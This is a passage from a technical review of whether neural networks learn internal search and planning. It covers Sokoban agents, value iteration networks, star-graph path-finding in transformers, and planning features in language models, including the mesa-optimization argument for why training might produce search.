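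*Boosting Inference with Guided Reasoning* (2026) compared one run of 768 steps with 16 randomly varied runs of 48 steps, which used the same total computation. The single run solved 95.7% of a sample of Sudokus, but the 16 runs solved more when the program chose among their answers using each run's own estimate that its answer was correct. The output that tells a network when to stop can therefore also serve as a value estimate in a search, although the researchers wrote this search themselves.

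## When training finds search without being given it

The DRC learned from rewards alone to lay out routes and revise them, while a maze network that also repeated a local step learned only to fill in dead ends. A generic network may fail to learn search because it has too few layers or too little width to represent it, because gradient descent doesn't find a search the network could represent, or because simpler rules already fit the training data and search would add nothing. A low score on a planning task could result from any of these.

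### Why training might produce a search

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019) gives theoretical reasons to expect that training can produce a mesa-optimizer, a learned algorithm that itself searches for good outputs. The main reason is variety. Training can tune rules in advance, but those rules have to cover every situation the network will meet, so the effort spreads thinly. A search puts all its effort into the situation at hand. A toy model expresses the trade-off:

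$$x^*=\arg\max_x\left[\frac{P-f(x)}{N}+x\right]$$

Here $P$ is the total optimisation that training can supply, $N$ is the number of situations, $x$ is the optimisation that the learned algorithm does itself in each situation, and $f(x)$ is the optimisation that training must use to build an algorithm capable of $x$. Optimisation is measured in bits, and each bit halves the set of policies still under consideration.

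Suppose $P$ is 10,000 and $f(x)=x^2$. With 10 situations, the best $x$ is 5, so search supplies 5 of the 1,002.5 bits that each situation receives. With 100 situations, search supplies 50 of the 125 bits. With 1,000 situations, training should use all of $P$ for search, which gives each situation 100 bits, compared with 10 from tuned rules alone.

The model assumes that every situation needs a completely different policy. Sokoban levels don't, since even a shallow DRC without memory between moves solved most of the ordinary ones. Counting layouts therefore overstates how strongly training favors search.

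The other reason training can produce search is that search is compact. A general maze solver has a shorter description than the turn-by-turn route through one long maze, so training that favours short descriptions might produce a solver even from a single maze. But such training favours the simplest procedure that fits, which may not be search. In mazes without loops, it was dead-end filling, which does not compare routes.

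Limits on computation time discourage search, because a network that has to answer quickly gains more from rules worked out during training. "Risks from Learned Optimization" conjectures that neither the smallest circuit that solves a problem nor the one with the fewest layers can be a mesa-optimizer. Memory relaxes the limit by letting a network continue a computation over several steps. The DRC moves in circles in Sokoban even though each step is penalized, which suggests that a small time penalty need not stop a network from taking extra time to compute.

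Gradient descent also has to be able to reach the search through successive versions of the network that mostly improve in performance, but a partly formed search algorithm may not improve performance at all.

### Six conditions and the experiments that varied them

The comparisons suggest six conditions that might help training find search. The most direct evidence on scale comes from *The Depth Ceiling* (Xu, Jettkant and Ruis, 2026), which trained transformers of very different sizes to find paths in small graphs.

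| Condition | What researchers varied | What changed | What else could explain it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enough sequential computation | Waiting steps before a trained DRC's first move | About 5 points more medium Sokoban levels solved | The control, a flat LSTM, was a weak player |
| Tied weights | Repeated layers against up to 528 separate ones, on bit strings | Only repeated layers coped with longer strings | The task offers no alternatives to compare |
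| Memory that matches the problem's layout | DRC against a flat LSTM in Sokoban | 99% against 74% solved | The flat network also squeezed the board through 200 units |
| Tasks too varied to memorise | 900,000 Sokoban levels against 1,000 | With 1,000, agents solved fewer even of their training levels | Small sets also contain fewer easy levels |
| A training signal that rewards foresight | Deep search against one step of look-ahead in MuZero's Sokoban targets | 88% of the full agent's score against 0% | The designers supplied the search that made the targets |
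| Scale | 1.6 million weights up to GPT-4o, on path-finding | Plans of three steps grew to five | Larger models had pretraining and fewer examples |

These experiments measured performance, but Bush et al. and Taufeeque et al. used probes and found plans even in a feedforward ResNet. Tied weights and recurrence may therefore help a network play well without being necessary for it to represent a plan.

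In these studies, researchers found plans only in networks whose layout matched the board, so it remains plausible that learning to plan requires such a layout. But they didn't look for plans in the flat LSTM, so it may have scored low because it planned poorly or because it didn't plan at all.

Variety may matter partly because it includes problems that range from easy to hard, as Guez and colleagues suspect of their large set of levels. The value iteration network also needed routes that gradually got longer when it was trained by reinforcement learning. An agent that can already plan two steps ahead only needs to repeat the same computation once more to plan three.

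### Iteration and locality, or the planning equations

The grid-based planners all repeat one operation many times, and each repetition passes information only between nearby cells. Neither feature depends on rewards or values. Perhaps the planners' performance came mostly from this iteration and locality, and little from the planning equations.

Results from two generic networks support this idea. The GPPN keeps the repeated local step but drops the maximum over actions, and it beat the VIN on mazes of moderate size even with the least data. The DRC also has no built-in reward map or maximum, yet it outscored the VIN slightly in the gridworld and by a wide margin in Sokoban.

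Two other results suggest that the built-in planning structure matters too. On paths of more than 100 steps, the GPPN failed almost completely, while DT-VIN, which stays close to value iteration, solved nearly all paths of up to 1,200 steps. The Predictron's ablations showed that adding up predicted rewards and discounts lowered its errors compared with equally deep networks that also had tied weights, so iteration can't explain the whole benefit there.

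Neither result isolates the effect of the equations, however. DT-VIN also had losses at intermediate layers, constrained weights and enough memory for far more layers. Apart from those training aids, its most clearly important feature was a kernel that differs from cell to cell, which is part of the model of the environment rather than the maximum over actions. The Predictron has no actions to compare, and its reward slots can be useful without holding real rewards.

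The hypothesis fits short distances well. Over long distances, the repeated step has to stay stable for hundreds of repetitions. Exact value iteration guarantees this, while the DRC's learned step broke down on a larger board. But recall and the progressive loss kept deep thinking networks working on very large mazes, so stability doesn't have to come from the planning equations. Training a GPPN with recall, the progressive loss, DT-VIN's intermediate losses and enough long paths would show how much the equations still add.

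### Able to represent a plan, unable to find it

Xu and colleagues designed their task so that the number of planning steps is known. A star graph has a central node from which $k$ branches extend, each $m$ nodes long. The model receives the list of edges in random order, the central node and the end node of one branch. It has to name the first node on that branch. The branches look identical from the centre, so the model has to connect the end to the beginning. With $m=2$ it could name the end node's neighbour, so the tests start at $m=3$.

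Each model trained on graphs of a single depth, and the training signal covered only the final answer. The model also had to answer in one forward pass, without writing out intermediate steps. Since guessing among more branches succeeds less often, Xu and colleagues converted accuracy to a skill score:

$$\text{skill}=\frac{\text{accuracy}-1/k}{1-1/k}$$

With four branches, an accuracy of 70% gives a skill of 0.6, and guessing gives 0. A model counted as planning at a given depth if its skill was significantly above zero for at least one of five branch counts.

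| Model | Training graphs | Greatest depth learned |
|---|---|---|
| Small transformer, 1.6 million weights | 100,000 | 3 |
| Qwen 2.5, 7 billion weights | 10,000 | 3 |
| Qwen 3, 8 billion weights | 10,000 | 4 |
| Qwen 2.5, 32 billion weights | 2,000 | 4 |
| Qwen 3, 32 billion weights | 2,000 | 5 |
| GPT-4o | 100 | 5 |

The small transformer scored perfectly at depth three with up to five branches and did no better than guessing at depth four. Increasing its layers from 8 to 32, adding attention heads, or widening the layers did not help. During training it first learned to name any neighbour of the central node. It then either jumped to near-perfect accuracy or memorised the training graphs.

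GPT-5.4, which Xu and colleagues couldn't fine-tune, reached depth seven with a few worked examples in the prompt. That model dates from March 2026, and later ones may go further. The shrinking training sets also make the effect of scale hard to judge. Xu and colleagues report that more data did not remove the limit for the open models, but fine-tuning GPT-4o cost too much for them to check this there.

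Several results suggest that the models failed to find a method they could have represented:

- **Greater depth at test time.** The larger Qwen 3 model, trained only at depth five, stayed above chance up to depth eight. Models trained directly at depths six, seven or eight never did.
- **Teaching, then compressing.** Xu and colleagues taught the small transformer to write out the steps and then gradually removed them from its training. It reached perfect accuracy at depth six with two branches, twice the depth it had found alone.
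- **Mixed depths.** Earlier work by Saparov and colleagues trained small transformers on short and long problems together, and these planned at least 15 steps ahead in one pass.

The compression result is the clearest evidence, because the final network again answers without writing out any steps. The method didn't fully extend to more complicated graphs, which shows where representation starts to matter. Xu and colleagues also trained models to keep writing out their steps, and these solved 20-step problems after only 20 training updates. That shows the task is easy to teach, but the written text serves as extra memory, so the result is little evidence of what a network can do in a single pass.

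The pattern of failures also suggests that the hard part is finding the method. At depth five, GPT-4o learned the task with two, three, five and ten branches but failed with four, whereas a model that lacked capacity should fail on the largest graphs first.

In *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search*, Ma and Sojoudi (2026) study depth-first search by a transformer that writes out each node it visits. They prove that a network with $k\geq 3$ layers can choose its next node by looking $1+2^{k-3}$ steps ahead, because each added layer roughly doubles the distance it covers. Four layers can look 3 steps ahead, and eight can look 33. An eight-layer network that finds only three-step plans falls far short of what its depth allows, although the construction in the proof may need a wider network than the one Xu and colleagues trained.

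Their other bound shows a real limit on what a single layer can represent. On a dense graph of $N$ nodes, a single layer needs a size of order $N^2$ even to choose the next node, where size means the number of attention heads times width times numerical precision. Two layers can run the whole search with a size of order $N\log N$. For 1,000 nodes, ignoring constant factors, the single layer needs a size of about a million and the two layers need about ten thousand.

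Ma and Sojoudi also prove that gradient flow, an idealised gradient descent with infinitely small steps, can train a two-layer transformer to perform depth-first search on unseen graphs. The training data are carefully chosen records of the search, including the backtracking. The proof therefore establishes that training can produce search when the data include every step, but not whether training on final answers alone would be enough.

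Hyper-VIN could represent value iteration, but gradient descent never found it. The untied transformers had the same problem on pointer-following puzzles and succeeded only after changes to their training.

Star graphs can be solved without search in the sense used for the DRC. The small transformer's attention concentrated on the path from the target back to the centre, which suggests that it traced the branch backwards. Each node on that path has only one predecessor, so the model never has to choose. If gradient descent struggles to find even this chain of look-ups, learning to compare several routes may be harder still. The DRC's training on Sokoban also included help that the star-graph training lacked, such as levels of mixed difficulty and a reward for each box placed on a target.

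### Planning the next few words

Ordinary language models train on text rather than puzzles, and the evidence for planning in them concerns upcoming words. In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) set two requirements for planning. The model must have an internal representation of a future word that causes it to write that word (forward planning), and the same representation must shape the words leading up to that word (backward planning). Predicting a later word with a probe isn't enough to meet these requirements.

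In Hanna and Ameisen's simplest test, a model completes a sentence such as "Someone who handles financial records is" with "a" or "an". Choosing "an" correctly requires anticipating "accountant". They tested Qwen-3 models with 0.6, 1.7, 4, 8 and 14 billion weights. The two smallest always chose "a", the next two improved with size, and the largest chose "an" in more than 80% of the cases that called for it.

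The researchers examined the models with transcoders, auxiliary networks that re-express part of a model's activity as a few active features, each ideally standing for one concept. They found features for the planned word. Setting these to zero made the right article less likely where the answer was "an", and multiplying them by five made it more likely where a model had failed. The multiplication also improved the 4- and 8-billion-weight models, so their failures seem to come from weak use of a mechanism they already have.

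Rhyming couplets require a longer plan. The largest model completed about 60% of couplets with a true rhyme. When Hanna and Ameisen strengthened the features for a different rhyme at the end of the first line, the larger models switched to it in at most about 40% of cases. But the words before the new rhyme didn't lead into it any better than the original words did. The models planned forward but hardly planned backward, whereas Anthropic researchers had earlier found both kinds of planning in Claude 3.5 Haiku.

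Using one family of models makes the trend with size easier to interpret, but depth and width grow together with the number of weights, so the study doesn't show which of them matters. It also found different mechanisms for articles and rhymes, which suggests that the models learned separate skills where these reduced the training error most. None of the tests shows a model comparing several possible sentences, so they are evidence of planning but not of search.

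Hanna and Ameisen suggest that the training signal may weaken the pressure to plan. During pretraining, the model predicts each word of a text after seeing the true words before it. If it wrongly predicts "a" where the text has "an", it still sees "an" before predicting the next word. An agent trained by reinforcement learning must continue from the situation its mistakes create, as a Sokoban agent does after pushing a box into a corner. Hanna and Ameisen expect reinforcement learning to produce more planning but did not test this.

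*What Is the Minimum Architecture for Prolepsis?* (Jacopin, 2026) uses "prolepsis" to mean an early commitment that later layers don't reverse. The paper studies rhymes in Gemma 2 2B (26 layers) and Llama 3.2 1B (16 layers). In one Gemma example, suppressing the features for the expected rhyme and injecting one for "around" at the last position of the prompt raised the probability of "around" from almost zero to 46%. The same intervention had no effect at any other position. Injecting a contradictory feature in later layers did not undo the choice.

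A July 2026 correction narrowed the claims considerably. In these two models, the intervention works directly before the model writes the rhyme but does nothing at the line break, where Claude 3.5 Haiku appeared to plan. The experiment therefore shows more about how a model chooses its next word than about how it plans a line.

Jacopin also saw candidate rhymes appear and fade in Llama's middle layers but persist to the output in Gemma. He suggests that 16 layers are enough to search for a rhyme but that keeping one until the output takes more. The correction presents this as a hypothesis, since the two models also differ in training data and design. The supporting test, in which he skipped groups of Gemma's layers, used only ten couplets per condition. "Search" here means that several words become likely, with no sign that the model works out their consequences. The DRC, by contrast, keeps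 revising its plan, perhaps because it rereads the board on every tick.

### Does a built-in search leave less for the network to learn?

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* suggests that designers might make learned search less likely by building an optimiser into the system. If the system already looks ahead with Monte Carlo tree search, there is less to gain from learning another search in the weights.

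Leela's policy network learned from games guided by tree search and still looks ahead in some positions, so built-in search doesn't prevent a network from learning to look ahead. But this example can't show whether the network would look further ahead if it had trained without search.

The video-planning experiment with the Viterbi algorithm is closer to a controlled test, and it supports the suggestion. When researchers removed the algorithm, the network trained through it planned worse than one that had never had it. Value prediction networks came to rely on their search in a similar way.

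The difference probably comes from where training measures the error. In the Viterbi network, training measures it after the algorithm has run, so the network can leave the ordering of steps to the algorithm. In AlphaZero and Leela, the policy network has to reproduce the search's move preferences without the search's help. The search reduces the network's work during play but gives it a training target that rewards foresight, so it could increase learned look-ahead instead of reducing it.

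A direct test would train identical chess networks with searches of different sizes, and one by model-free methods with no search, until all played equally well without search. Researchers could then look for representations of future moves in each network and edit them, as they did with the DRC. A smaller first step would be to compare the original Chessformer network with the version that Miłosz and colleagues trained further by self-play without search. This would show whether look-ahead grows once the network has to play on its own, although the further training added so little strength that any change may be small.
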